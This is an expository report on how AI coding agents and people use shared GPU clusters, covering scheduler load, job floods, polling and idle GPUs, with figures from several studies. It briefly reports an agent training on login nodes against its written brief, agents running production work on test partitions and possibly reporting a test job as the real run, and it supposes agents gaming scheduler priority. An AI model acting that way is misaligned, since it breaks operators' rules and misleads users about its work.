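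The effort of submitting jobs by hand may also restrain researchers, though there is little direct evidence that it does. A person has to write the script, wait, read the log and decide what to try next. Zheng and colleagues say today's clusters are designed for users who work intermittently and submit "a modest number of well-formed jobs". But effort was never a firm barrier, because one command can submit a job array with thousands of tasks. The University of Arizona also tells users in its *Best Practices* not to run scripts that automate job submission, which suggests that some do.

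Operators also appeal to self-interest. The University of Surrey's *HPC Etiquette* warns that people who repeatedly leave requested resources unused may lose fair-share priority.

### How people game schedulers

Rules against manipulation are common on these pages. Virginia Tech bans submitting dummy jobs to hold a place in the queue and repeatedly submitting and cancelling jobs to gain priority. A placeholder can work on Slurm because waiting jobs gain priority with age and, as described earlier, Slurm reads most of a job's files only when the job needs them. Someone could submit a job on Monday that calls a training program and not write the program until Thursday. The ban suggests that somebody has tried something like this, but we can't tell from it how many people do.

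Two better-described cases come from companies. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 conference talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, presents both as real examples of users cheating a scheduler. The first was at a cloud provider that ran MapReduce, a system that splits data processing into "map" tasks, which work through pieces of the data, and "reduce" tasks, which combine the results. The provider had separate quotas for the two. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they wrote their map work to run in the reduce slots.

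The second took place at a search company, which gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example at 80% utilization. Users added busy-loops, code that keeps a processor working without producing anything. The company had wanted to reward useful work but measured activity instead. An operator who cancels jobs with idle GPUs faces the same problem, since a few lines of pointless arithmetic would make an abandoned GPU look busy.

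Ghodsi and colleagues designed their scheduler so that users can't gain by lying about a job's needs. It tries to equalize users' shares of their dominant resources, where a user's dominant resource is the one she holds the largest fraction of. In one of their examples, two users, here called Ann and Bob, share a cluster with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Ann's tasks each need one processor and 4 GB, and Bob's each need three processors and 1 GB. Ann gets three tasks, which take two-thirds of the memory, and Bob gets two, which take two-thirds of the processors. If Ann claimed to need 8 GB per task, the scheduler would count her as reaching her share sooner, and she would have room for fewer than two tasks. However, the method doesn't immediately penalize a user who honestly requests a GPU and then leaves it idle.

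### Padded time requests

Asking for a realistic amount of time is the courtesy that researchers have measured best. In *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2* (2001), Mu'alem and Feitelson compared requested and actual run times for about 175,000 jobs on three supercomputers, at Cornell, in San Diego and in Stockholm, between 1996 and 2000. Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and ended normally, a job was roughly as likely to use a tenth of its requested time as nine-tenths. Many jobs used exactly 100% of their requested time, but the system had killed about 95% or more of those for running out of time.

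The spike also helps explain why people pad their time requests. A person who asks for too little time can lose the whole run, while asking for too much may only delay its start. Mu'alem and Feitelson concluded that users care much more about avoiding a lost run than about helping the scheduler.

They then tested in simulation how much the padding mattered. They replaced each request with a random figure between the job's true run time and some multiple of it, and calculated the average slowdown, roughly the time from submission to completion divided by the run time. On the Stockholm workload, under a form of backfill that protects only the first job in the queue, the slowdown was 67.6 with perfect requests, which match the true run time. Random requests of up to four times the true run time lowered it to 62.7, but the users' real requests raised it to 84.0. At Cornell, however, the real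 requests did slightly better than perfect ones, and in San Diego perfect requests beat both the random and the real ones.

Tsafrir and Feitelson later explained in *The Dynamics of Backfilling* why artificial padding can help. Suppose a large job is waiting for two running jobs that will end after four and six hours, but whose owners requested twice as long. The scheduler reserves hour 12 for the large job, although it could start at hour 6. When the first running job ends at hour 4, the scheduler starts a smaller job that needs four hours and has requested eight, because it fits before hour 12. The large job then can't begin until hour 8. With accurate requests, the scheduler would have reserved hour 6 for the large job and held the smaller one back.

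This can happen several times before hour 12. Each time the remaining gap is shorter, so only shorter jobs fit. The scheduler gets closer to running the shortest jobs first, which lowers the average wait but makes the job that was first in line wait longer. Tsafrir and Feitelson therefore see doubled requests as trading fairness for performance.

When people pad their run-time requests, they choose round numbers. About 90% of jobs use the same 20 values, and the most popular value is usually the longest the site allows. When most requests look alike, the scheduler can't pick out short jobs to backfill gaps. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, in *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, call it a myth that inaccurate estimates improve scheduling. In their simulations of four workloads, average waits and slowdowns generally improved when true run times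 replaced users' requests, and doubling the figures helped even more when they were accurate to begin with.

It isn't clear that people could make much more accurate requests if they tried. Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) removed the threat of killing the job and offered users a tangible reward for accuracy. About half of the users gave a better estimate, but the average accuracy barely changed. At least some padding therefore seems to come from not knowing how long a job will take, which neither courtesy nor a reward can fix. Tsafrir and colleagues had the scheduler predict run times instead. It still used the user's request to decide when to kill the job, but it planned using the average run time of that user's last two completed jobs. This improved performance significantly in simulation.

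### How often people comply

For most of the other courtesies, nobody seems to have published a compliance rate. The closest source is a questionnaire about cluster users' habits by Schlagkamp, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues (2016). Its 53 items covered how people work and how they react when resources are scarce. Only 23 people answered it, all at TU Dortmund University, so even a direct question about courtesy wouldn't have given a reliable rate for researchers in general.

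Old job logs offer some indirect evidence about testing before scaling up. On the three machines that Mu'alem and Feitelson studied, between 23% and 33% of jobs ran for less than 90 seconds. In the Stockholm log, many of these short jobs released their first node before the last one was ready, probably because they failed on loading. Mu'alem and Feitelson suspect the same happened on the other two machines. People were submitting broken jobs in large numbers long before agents existed. But those machines had no GPUs and were probably used mostly for simulation, so the rates may not apply to a machine-learning cluster today.

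Some operators have measured idle GPUs among human users, and Zheng and colleagues recorded people and agents on the same cluster. But nobody appears to have counted how often people warn their colleagues, hold back a job array at a busy time or ignore a polite email. There is therefore little evidence for judging whether agents are ruder than people on a shared cluster, beyond the few behaviors that someone has measured in both. Even for those behaviors, Zheng and colleagues caution that the people who use agents are a different group from those who don't.

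### Which restraints carry over to an agent

Courtesies that depend on measurement should carry over well to agents. An agent can run the five-minute baseline, look up how long the last two runs took and set the time limit to match, which people tend to find tedious. The Harvard finding that agents seldom repeat a failed memory request is encouraging, although it concerns memory and not time. Somebody can also give an agent a list of courtesies to read, but that isn't always enough. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the researchers' written brief prohibited training on login nodes, but the agent did it once anyway, so they installed a script that rejected such commands.

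Agents mostly remove the restraint that comes from the effort of submitting jobs. Zheng and colleagues found that agents issued commands at about 21 times the human rate, and an agent can submit another job without its user typing anything or perhaps even noticing. She may pay for the model's output, which could discourage some pointless attempts, but that charge doesn't depend on how long the queue is.

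Reputation and sanctions still apply to the user. Her name is on the jobs, her lab loses priority and Virginia Tech would write to her supervisor. These consequences change the agent's behavior only if she notices and then stops the agent or gives it new instructions. An agent can list the queue and see that 40 people are waiting, but it has no social ties to them, and it may not know which jobs its user would give up for them.

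Complaints can also fail to reach the agent. Suppose a colleague notices at 11 p.m. that eight GPUs have been idle for hours under the user's name and sends her a polite email, as the Martinos Center suggests. The user is asleep, and unless she has connected the agent to her inbox, it won't see the message and can go on submitting jobs until she wakes up. A person who launches a large array before bed creates the same problem, but the array can only run the jobs she put in it.

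## Do agents flood the queue?

On Harvard's cluster in July 2026, people who used agents each submitted about five times as many jobs as people who didn't. The agents also ran more very short jobs, cancelled more jobs and queried Slurm more often. All of this adds to the scheduler's load, but nobody seems to have published a measurement, at Harvard or elsewhere, of whether it makes other people wait longer.

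### What the Harvard study recorded

Zheng and colleagues combined scheduler logs with a record of what ran on the login nodes. Between July 7 and August 1, 2026, 1,611 users submitted 7,088,836 jobs, which used 35.7 million CPU-hours and 724,120 GPU-hours. Monitoring software on the login nodes recorded the running processes every five minutes. A lighter program checked terminal sessions and known harnesses five times a second, so the researchers could reconstruct the order in which a session submitted a job, read its log and edited the code.

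The researchers attributed each command to an agent or a person by tracing which process had started it. For example, if Claude Code opens a shell and the shell runs `sbatch`, the command counts as an agent's. If an agent writes a script and its user then runs it by hand, the command counts as the user's. The researchers left out processes they couldn't trace to a harness or a terminal.

Agent users were 19.5% of the users observed, but they submitted 55.8% of the jobs and used 42.7% of the GPU-hours and 29.1% of the CPU core-hours. Per person, they submitted 5.2 times as many jobs as other users and used 3.1 times as many GPU-hours, so their average job used about 40% less GPU time than other users' jobs.

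Zheng and colleagues also compared how agents and people handle their jobs:

| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to resubmit after checking and editing | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Resubmissions within 10 minutes | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Resubmissions within three hours | 91.3% | 88.8% |
| Jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Jobs over within one minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |
| Jobs over within five minutes | 55.9% | 53.9% |
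| Scheduler queries per submitted job | 3.18 | 1.87 |
| Jobs sent to the test partition | 1.07% | 0.29% |

Most of these differences fit a pattern of quick trials, in which an agent submits a job to see whether the code starts, reads the first lines of output, cancels the job if something is wrong, and tries again. Zheng and colleagues saw agents cancel running jobs shortly after reading their logs and submit a new job after most cancellations. The median gap between cancellations was 3.2 minutes for agents and 32.5 minutes for people.

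A high cancellation rate isn't necessarily bad for other users. Someone who submits a broken 12-hour job and goes to lunch may hold a GPU for an hour before noticing, while an agent that cancels the same job after two minutes frees the GPU for others. Agents also cancelled some jobs that were still waiting, which had used no GPU time but had added to the scheduler's work. The study doesn't report what share of the cancelled jobs were still waiting.

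The difference in job length is almost entirely in jobs that last less than a minute, which make up a larger share of agents' jobs than of people's. Jobs that last between one and five minutes are more common among people, at 45% of their jobs compared with 23% of agents'. Zheng and colleagues don't separate crashes from successful tests, so a program that fails while loading and a ten-second check that works both count as very short jobs.

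At least one habit of agents reduces pointless submissions. They repeat a memory request that has just failed only 3% of the time, compared with 40% for people. The new request may still be a poor one, because an agent could ask for far more memory than the job needs.

### Are agent users just heavier users?

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that agent users and other users are different populations. The researchers who adopted agents early may already have been running the most jobs, in which case they would have accounted for much of the 55.8% even without agents.

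The totals partly support this. If the shares apply to the whole cluster, about 314 agent users each submitted around 12,600 jobs in 26 days, or about 480 a day. An agent that resubmitted one job every 16.3 minutes, day and night, would submit about 90 a day. Several agents working in parallel could explain part of the difference, but most of the jobs probably came from commands that submit many at once, such as a job array. A person can type those commands too, and users without agents averaged about 90 jobs a day, more than most people would submit one by one.

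When people submit jobs in bulk, a small number of submissions can account for much of a cluster's job count. *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (Garénaux and Bodin, 2026) examines two weeks of records from Jean Zay, a French national supercomputer, one in October 2025 and one in March 2026. It defines a burst as jobs that one user submits to the same partition within five minutes, with the same number of cores and GPUs. Fewer than 150 bursts, each of more than 100 jobs, made up 50% to 60% of all jobs.

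If Harvard's workload is similarly lopsided, a few people could greatly change the share of jobs attributed to agent users. Suppose ten researchers use scripts they wrote years ago to submit 200,000 jobs each in the month, or 28% of the cluster's jobs in total. If all ten install Claude Code to tidy up their plotting code, and the study counts all of a user's jobs as an agent user's, that share rises by 28 percentage points even though nobody has changed how they use the queue.

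It isn't clear how far Zheng and colleagues count by user. They attribute the 55.8% to "users running coding agents" in one place and to agents in another. They also don't make clear whether an array of 1,000 tasks counts towards that figure as one submission or 1,000.

The test-partition figures suggest that the 55.8% includes jobs people submitted themselves. Agents sent 1.07% of their jobs to that partition, and people sent 0.29% of theirs. Zheng and colleagues describe agents as over-represented there by a factor of 2.285 relative to their cluster-wide rate. If the factor compares agents' jobs with all jobs, then about 0.47% of all jobs went to the test partition, which would mean agents submitted about 23% of all jobs. The remaining 33 percentage points of the 55.8% could be jobs that agent users submitted by hand. But the researchers don't explain how they calculated the factor, and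 it may compare something else.

This problem is less likely to affect the figures on cancellations and job length, because they appear to describe jobs that agents themselves submitted. A few users could still distort them. For example, one agent that resubmitted a crashing job 50,000 times over a weekend would raise the share of very short jobs among all agent jobs, and the study doesn't break that share down by user.

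Comparing the same people before and after they started using an agent would be more informative. Harvard could probably do at least part of this, because FASRC keeps six months of job records in Slurm and archives older ones. The old records don't identify which commands came from an agent, but they would show whether today's agent users were already submitting thousands of jobs last year.

### Two hundred five-minute trials

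Suppose an agent runs 200 trials of a small model, each with different settings and each taking five minutes on one GPU. The trials use 1,000 GPU-minutes, or about 16.7 GPU-hours. A single job that ran them one after another would use the same amount, and fair-share would count the same usage against the lab either way.

Slurm has to decide where and when to run the single job once, but it has to make that decision 200 times for the separate trials. At the agents' average of 3.18 queries per job, the trials also add about 636 status checks, compared with about three for the single job. A person who submitted the same 200 jobs and checked them at the human average would make 374 checks.

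Spread over 16.7 hours, 636 checks average less than one a minute. But if 20 trials run at a time, they finish in 50 minutes, and the checks arrive at about 13 a minute. NERSC recommends at most one or two queries a minute across all of a user's jobs.

Short trials can waste GPU time as well. If each one spends its first minute loading the model and data, loading takes up 3.3 of the 16.7 GPU-hours. Research Computing at the University of North Carolina has seen inference jobs, which run a trained model instead of training one, take orders of magnitude longer to get a GPU and load the model than to do the inference itself. It therefore suggests that jobs should ideally run for at least an hour.

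A compromise is to put ten trials in each job. That makes 20 jobs of 50 minutes, with 20 scheduling decisions and about 64 status checks. If the ten trials can share the loaded data, the GPUs also spend 20 minutes on loading instead of 200. But the agent may have to wait for a slot long enough for all ten trials, and it can't easily change the later trials in a job without interrupting the earlier ones.

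### Why small jobs start sooner

Backfill favors short jobs, so an agent or a person in a hurry has a good reason to split work up. Suppose one GPU is free for the next 40 minutes, after which Slurm has reserved it for a large job. A job that requests 17 hours can't use that gap, but a five-minute trial with a ten-minute limit can. As each trial ends, another can start if at least ten minutes remain, so about seven trials could finish before the large job starts.

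Operators tell their users about this advantage. *SLURM Best Practice*, from New Zealand's research computing service, NeSI, advises people to shorten their jobs because long ones spend more time in the queue. NERSC suggests dividing a long simulation into many small jobs, each continuing from the last one's checkpoint. NeSI also tells users with many jobs of less than five minutes to combine them, which reduces the load on the scheduler. Submitting the 200 trials separately would follow its advice to keep jobs short but not its advice to combine them.

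Requesting less hardware also seems to shorten the wait. In the October week on Jean Zay, once Garénaux and Bodin had removed the large bursts, jobs on the CPU partition that started within 45 seconds averaged 35 cores, while those that waited longer averaged 102. The pattern was less consistent on other partitions and in the March week.

Harvard's test partitions are even more attractive. FASRC says they offer immediate access, and it doesn't charge jobs there to fair-share. An agent limited to two jobs at a time on gpu_test could run the 200 trials in 8 hours 20 minutes without lowering its lab's priority, if each trial runs as fast on half an A100 as on a whole one. Two hundred short trials might count as the experimentation that FASRC allows there, so a finding that agents use test partitions more often than people do doesn't by itself show misuse. Zheng and colleagues did also see agents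 running production work on test partitions, but they don't report how many such jobs there were, and about 99% of agents' jobs went to other partitions.

Zheng and colleagues raise the possibility that agents could deliberately game the scheduler. If a cluster gave extra priority to jobs that users marked as trials, an agent could cut a production run into five-minute pieces and save a checkpoint after each one. They present this as hypothetical and don't report seeing it. Agents looking for the shortest queue could explain the 3.7-fold difference in use of the test partition, but so could agents testing their code more often.

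### How many jobs and queries a scheduler can take

Schedulers differ greatly in how many jobs they can handle per second. SchedMD's *High Throughput Computing Administration Guide* gives a validated, sustained rate of 500 simple jobs a second. SchedMD's *Slurm job submission interval* (2019), a support ticket from a NASA laboratory, describes a controller (the central Slurm program) that handled ten new jobs a second but came to a halt at twenty. The limit depends on the hardware, the settings and the jobs themselves.

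Harvard's 7.09 million jobs averaged 3.2 a second, well below the rate that stopped NASA's controller. But jobs arrive in bursts, so a low average doesn't rule out overload. According to FASRC's guide to common errors, Slurm commands usually time out because too many jobs are arriving or, occasionally, finishing at once. In its advice on mass submission, FASRC warns that users who do it badly can overload the scheduler and bring the cluster "to a grinding halt".

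*Short jobs*, from Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC), explains how short jobs harm other users. Most of Slurm's scheduling code doesn't run in parallel, so more processors won't make it much faster. When the average job is too short, the scheduler falls behind, and in extreme cases ordinary commands hang or fail. Programs that run across several nodes may also fail to launch, even after Slurm has allocated their nodes, because they need to contact the scheduler to start. NSC also checks each node's health between jobs, which takes a few seconds. That adds little to a two-hour job but a lot to a five-second one.

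NSC asks that most jobs run longer than ten minutes, but it also encourages a short test before any new kind of production run. It sets no fixed limit on short jobs: "A single 5 second job is OK. Ten thousand such jobs are not OK." More than half of all jobs at Harvard, from agents and people alike, would miss NSC's ten-minute target.

An operator can't always identify troublesome jobs in advance. In *Feature request*, a post to a Slurm mailing list, an administrator describes users whose jobs request three or four hours but finish in under 30 seconds. A filter based only on the request wouldn't catch them. The administrator limits each user to 80% of the cluster, but says fast-finishing jobs can bog Slurm down using far less than that. The post asks for a cap on how many jobs may start per minute, which would slow an array of 15-second tasks but barely affect an array of hour-long ones.

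Status checks also put load on the same scheduler. The average of 3.18 checks per job is modest, since a person might check an important job three times. High-volume users are more worrying. Among them, Zheng and colleagues found that agents made up to 14 times as many queries per job as people did. The agents often polled in tight loops, and the example given has no pause between checks. Even an agent that paused for ten seconds between checks would make 30 checks during a five-minute trial, or 6,000 over the 200 trials.

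Zheng and colleagues expect this query traffic to grow faster than the number of jobs. Total queries equal the number of jobs multiplied by the queries per job, so if both double, the total quadruples. The study covers less than a month, so continued growth in both is a projection.

A draft of the *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, says that tools which poll every few seconds can slow Slurm for everybody or make it totally unresponsive, and that such accidents have already happened there. It doesn't say that agents caused them, and people's own scripts can poll just as fast. CHTC, the University of Wisconsin's centre for high-throughput computing, tells people not to let agents poll its scheduler in tight loops.

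An agent can usually avoid polling. With Slurm's `--dependency` option, it can submit an analysis job along with the training job and tell Slurm to start the analysis only if the training succeeds. FASRC recommends this over repeated checks, although it warns that chains of more than two or three dependent jobs slow the scheduler significantly. The option is less useful for an agent that needs to read the results before deciding what to run next. Such an agent could check every few minutes instead of every few seconds, which would add little delay on a five-minute trial.

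### Did other people wait longer?

The best evidence of harm would be longer waits for people who don't use agents, but Zheng and colleagues report no waiting times for any group. They also don't report how long Slurm took to answer commands or how often commands failed. They mention that FASRC had already seen frequent increases in load from rapid trial and error, but not how large the increases were or whether users noticed.

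A rise in the cluster's average wait wouldn't by itself show harm, because people who submit in bulk mostly wait behind their own jobs. If the 200 trials run 20 at a time, the first 20 start immediately and the last 20 wait 45 minutes. The trials wait more than 20 minutes on average, even if they delay nobody else's job.

Garénaux and Bodin found this pattern on Jean Zay. For more than 40% of jobs, the wait rose with the job's position in its burst (correlation above 0.8). When they removed about 100 large bursts from the October records and 165 from the March records, most of the long waits disappeared. Roughly half of the remaining jobs had started within 45 seconds. Fair-share on Jean Zay has a half-life of 14 days, but the delay didn't carry over from one burst to the next, so they suspect that a separate mechanism slows bulk submissions. A cap on each user's running jobs could produce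 the same pattern. They didn't separate agents from people or measure whether a burst delayed other users' jobs.

They did find that waits depended on how full the machine was. On one of Jean Zay's GPU partitions in October, jobs that started within 45 seconds arrived when the partition was 61% full on average, and jobs that waited longer arrived when it was 89% full. If Harvard's queues behave similarly, the agent users' 42.7% share of GPU-hours probably affects other people's waits more than their 55.8% share of submissions does. Two hundred five-minute trials use as much GPU time as one 16.7-hour job.

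The timing of agents' jobs matters for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues found that agents keep working through nights and weekends. In the October week on Jean Zay, two GPU partitions were less busy at the weekend. Jobs that agents submit at such times may use GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. Zheng and colleagues don't say what share of agents' jobs ran when the cluster had spare capacity.

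One user's queued jobs can still block other people's under some settings. The Eddy/Rivas Lab's *Running Jobs on Our RC Machines*, an undated guide from a Harvard biology lab, says that Slurm on Harvard's cluster examines only the first 1,500 jobs in the queue when it chooses what to run next. Harvard caps each user at 10,100 jobs, more than six times that number. The lab's own machines take jobs in order of arrival, so one member who floods the queue can keep a colleague's job from running at all. On the general partitions, fair-share should eventually move a heavy lab's jobs further back and let other people's jobs into the first 1,500.

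An outage at a model provider would offer a natural test of whether agents delay other people's jobs. For a few hours, most agents that depend on the provider would stop submitting jobs, while people without agents carried on. If those people's jobs started sooner than on comparable days, agents were probably delaying them. Slurm records when each job arrives and starts, so an operator could check this with existing data. AI companies could do the same for their internal clusters, where agents may well submit a larger share of the jobs, but none seems to have published such a comparison of waiting times.

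### Do agents submit more jobs than they were asked to?

An agent's instructions often don't specify a number of jobs, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent has submitted too many. For example, a user who asks for the best learning rate might expect ten trials or a thousand. A test can count excess jobs only if its task specifies a definite amount of work.

At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Sochat and Milroy asked an agent to run one simulation on a small cloud cluster (*Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work*, 2026). The simulation used LAMMPS, a program that models the motion of atoms. They phrased the request in 432 ways, from exact commands to a vague instruction to run LAMMPS. The agent had to write the job request, submit it, check that the job had started properly and return its job number. The software logged the agent's every action, so Sochat and Milroy could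 see whether it had submitted extra jobs.

The agent completed the simulation in 423 of the 432 runs, or 97.9%. The task needed one job per run, and the agent submitted slightly more than that on average. Sochat and Milroy attribute the extra jobs to retries after failed attempts. Most of the agent's other unrequested actions were harmless, such as looking at the queue or at the cluster's resources.

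The nine failures are harder to interpret because Sochat and Milroy explain them in two ways. In one passage, they say that in most of the nine the agent requested too few resources. They think it fell back on a small one-node test after something went wrong, then reported the test's job number as if it were the real run's. In another passage, they attribute seven of the nine to faults in the scheduler or the job itself. If the first explanation is right, the agent ran trial jobs that nobody had requested, but only a few.

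In a further 220 runs across six cloud clusters, agents made too few attempts. Each agent could retry up to ten times if a program failed to start, but nobody had told it that it could. Some programs crashed because of a network problem, and Sochat and Milroy concluded that the agent had probably given up too early.

These experiments mainly tested whether an agent can do the job. Sochat and Milroy emptied the queue between runs in the 432-run test, so extra jobs could not delay anyone. They also allowed up to ten attempts at each task and required the agent to look at the system at least twice, so some status checks were compulsory. The task was complete after one successful simulation, so the agent had no reason to run another.

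An agent searching for a better model has a reason to submit more jobs, because another trial might always lower the error. A more demanding test would give an agent this goal on a busy cluster, tell it in writing to submit no more than 20 jobs, set the scheduler's own cap far higher, and count how many jobs it submits. No one appears to have published such a test.

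## Do agents hold GPUs they are not using?

Agents do leave reserved GPUs idle, and researchers have measured how much in several tests. Nobody seems to have measured whether agents do it more than people on a shared cluster. People also leave GPUs idle. On one academic cluster in early 2026, GPUs were active for only 61% of the time that long jobs held them.

### How an agent leaves a GPU idle

In *My Experiment Agent Had a GPU Problem*, Liu (2025) describes building an agent to run machine-learning experiments and starting it on a laboratory's cluster of Nvidia A40 GPUs. Between runs, the agent planned, wrote code and sometimes waited for Liu to review its approach. Meanwhile, Liu writes, "The GPU just sits there. Idle." Liu gives no measurements, and the post recommends Modal, a cloud service whose party Liu had attended the day before.

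An agent holds eight GPUs for 12 hours. It spends 10 minutes reading results and editing code, runs an experiment on all eight GPUs for 20 minutes, and repeats. It completes 24 cycles, and 32 of the 96 GPU-hours, or a third, are idle.

If the agent submits each run as a separate batch job, it holds no GPUs while it thinks. But if each job waits 30 minutes in the queue, a cycle takes an hour and the agent finishes only 12 cycles. This frees 64 GPU-hours for other people, but the agent's user gets half as many results, so the long allocation is again the better choice for a user in a hurry.

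An agent can avoid the trade-off if it has two independent questions to work on, because it can prepare a run for one while a job for the other is in the queue:

| Arrangement | Runs finished in 12 hours | GPU-hours reserved | GPU-hours idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One allocation held throughout | 24 | 96 | 32 |
| Separate jobs, one at a time | 12 | 32 | 0 |
| Separate jobs, two questions in parallel | 24 | 64 | 0 |

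The last row assumes that the extra jobs don't lengthen the queue. The approach in that row also doesn't help with a single question where each run depends on the previous result.

When runs are longer, GPUs spend a smaller share of their time idle while the agent thinks. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the agent's median substantive run took about 2.5 hours. If an agent held its GPUs and thought for ten minutes before each such run, they would be idle for only 6% of the time. Waiting for a person can waste far more GPU time. If the harness pauses for approval at midnight and the user answers at 8 a.m., eight GPUs sit idle for 64 GPU-hours, twice as much as in the 12-hour example.

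The zeros in the table also slightly understate idle time for batch jobs, because a job holds its GPUs while it starts up. VESSL AI's *Don't tie a GPU to your agent*, a blog post from a company that sells GPU time, describes five-minute training runs that each need another three or four minutes for downloads, compilation and logging. Run one after another on a single H100, they leave the GPU idle for nearly half the time. The company recommends submitting them as separate parallel jobs, which cut the time for 16 runs from about two hours to 40 minutes. But the bill was $5.28 either way, at $2.39 an hour. That is about eight GPU-minutes per run, so each separate job was still billed for about three minutes without training.

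### No work, or only a little

"Idle" can mean several things, and the differences affect both the size of the problem and what anyone can do about it. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the activity of 756 GPUs on an academic cluster every second from February 4 to March 7, 2026. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, they divided the GPU time into three states:

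- For 24% of the time, no program was loaded on the GPU. This happens, for example, when a job begins by downloading a large model.
- For 15%, a program was loaded but did almost nothing. Compute and memory activity stayed below 5%, and data transfer below 1 GB a second, for at least five seconds.
- For the remaining 61%, the GPU was active.

An agent that reserves a GPU and then edits code would mostly leave the GPU idle with no program loaded. If the agent leaves a model in the GPU's memory while it thinks, the idle GPU also wastes electricity. In one job that Lei and colleagues traced, the GPU drew about 110 watts with an inactive program loaded and about 35 watts after the program ended.

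Even an active GPU may be doing very little. An Nvidia A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of hardware that do its arithmetic. Most people check utilization with `nvidia-smi`, which reports the share of time during which anything is running on the GPU. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a job using only one of the 108 SMs can show up as 100% utilization.

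Sheinberg and colleagues recorded how many streaming multiprocessors (SMs) were busy, ten times a second, on a Princeton research cluster with 319 GPUs. They analysed 7,399 jobs from ten days in fall 2024. Half of the jobs used less than 5% of the SMs on average, but jobs that never used their GPUs accounted for only 2.82% of the reserved GPU time. On that cluster, light use was a much bigger problem than GPUs that sat idle for an entire job.

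Idle and underused GPUs also need different remedies. If a GPU has no work, the operator can end the job and give the GPU to someone else, usually with little loss to the job's owner. Ending a job that uses a twentieth of its GPU would destroy work in progress, so the operator would have to let a second job share the GPU or move the first one to a smaller slice.

### How much GPU time people leave idle

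The figures for human users vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Princeton's 2.82% covers only jobs that were idle from start to finish, so it would exclude a 12-hour job that used its GPU for one minute. Lei and colleagues count idle seconds within jobs, which gives 39% for the first two states combined.

Reserved GPUs sit idle much more in interactive work. *NotebookOS* (2025) examines three months of notebook sessions, in which people run code a piece at a time and look at the results. Reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time. Nearly 70% of the GPUs did nothing during the entire session they were assigned to, and about three-quarters of sessions used their GPUs at most 5% of the time.

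A notebook user is probably the fairest comparison for an agent inside a long allocation, because both alternate between running code and deciding what to run next. The agent in the 12-hour example left its GPUs idle for 33% of the time, which would be a large improvement on the 81% for notebook users. Agents don't take breaks, but they may have to wait for a person to approve their commands.

Low utilization on shared GPU clusters isn't new. According to Sheinberg and colleagues, a 2019 study of Microsoft's Philly cluster was among the first to report it on a large shared cluster for deep learning. The Philly researchers sampled the GPUs every 100 seconds and blamed much of the waste on slow networks and the need to start all of a job's GPUs together. At Princeton, average compute utilization was still only 29% in 2024, while the median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days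 for several.

The newest of these figures may reflect agents' GPU use as well as people's. The Princeton data predate the release of Claude Code, so coding agents probably had little effect on them. By February 2026, some users of the cluster that Lei and colleagues studied were probably running agents, but the published breakdown of GPU time doesn't separate agents' use from people's.

### What the Harvard figures show

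Zheng and colleagues also measured GPU utilization on Harvard's cluster in July 2026. They sorted GPU jobs by how heavily they used the GPU's compute and its memory:

| Use of the GPU | Share of jobs |
|---|---|
| Heavy on both compute and memory | 21% |
| Heavy on compute only | 22% |
| Heavy on memory only | 12% |
| Low on both | 44% |

Zheng and colleagues pooled the jobs of people and agents to get the 44% figure, so it doesn't show that agents leave GPUs idle more often than people do. "Low" also includes light use, and they don't state the cutoff between low and heavy.

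The table counts jobs, not GPU time, and the two can differ widely when many jobs are short. At Princeton, jobs that lasted less than a minute and never used their GPU made up 14.1% of all jobs but 0.02% of the reserved GPU time. About a third of agents' jobs at Harvard ended within a minute. If many of those were GPU jobs that failed while loading, agents could have raised the 44% considerably without wasting much GPU time.

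Zheng and colleagues could perhaps calculate GPU utilization separately for agents' jobs and people's jobs, because they recorded utilization and told the two apart when comparing cancellations and run times. But their method would probably miss agents that run on a reserved GPU node, which are among the most likely to leave GPUs idle.

### Tests of agents that have GPUs to themselves

Measurements that cover only agents come from experiments in which each agent or team had its own GPUs. For *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) built a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs. The agent writes and launches scripts as usual, an eight-hour job takes eight hours, and the agent gets back the original run's results. Since the researchers know the right answer to each task in advance, they can work out which jobs an agent needed to reach it.

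Pakhomov and colleagues gave agents nine research tasks, most with four GPUs, which stayed reserved until the agent answered. Across 148 runs with eight models, 52% of the GPU time went to work the answer needed, 22% went to work it didn't need, and 26% was idle. The study kept only tasks on which agents wasted a lot of time and simple fixes hadn't helped, so these figures aren't estimates for agents in general.

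Only 5% of the GPU time was idle while a job was ready to run, so the agents rarely forgot to launch something. More often, they launched jobs in a bad order. Two of the tasks asked for the same 40 evaluations, one of which took 8.1 hours, and one task's brief listed it 36th. Agents tended to reach it late, which left the other three GPUs with nothing to do while it finished. A person might have made the same mistake, because the files didn't list how long each evaluation would take.

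On another task, Claude Opus 5.5 ran the same 16 training jobs in each of three attempts. The fastest attempt held GPUs for 6.9 GPU-hours and the slowest for 14.7. In the slowest, the agent prepared its data with one processor task per dataset, "so document order stays canonical", and all four GPUs were idle for two hours between batches of training.

In a campaign on real GPUs, described in *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPUs sat idle waiting for their agents for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents each had a node of eight GPUs, and they had 104 hours to train a small language model. Jobs held the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, and the GPUs were computing for about 75% of those available hours.

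The agents were busy for about 9% of the campaign and spent 87% of it waiting for jobs. The jobs ran in the background, so each agent could keep several experiments going and get each result as soon as it arrived. Most of the lost GPU time was inside the jobs. For example, jobs and evaluations spent about 90 GPU-hours starting up, and in one kind of training the GPUs waited for the slowest answer in each batch.

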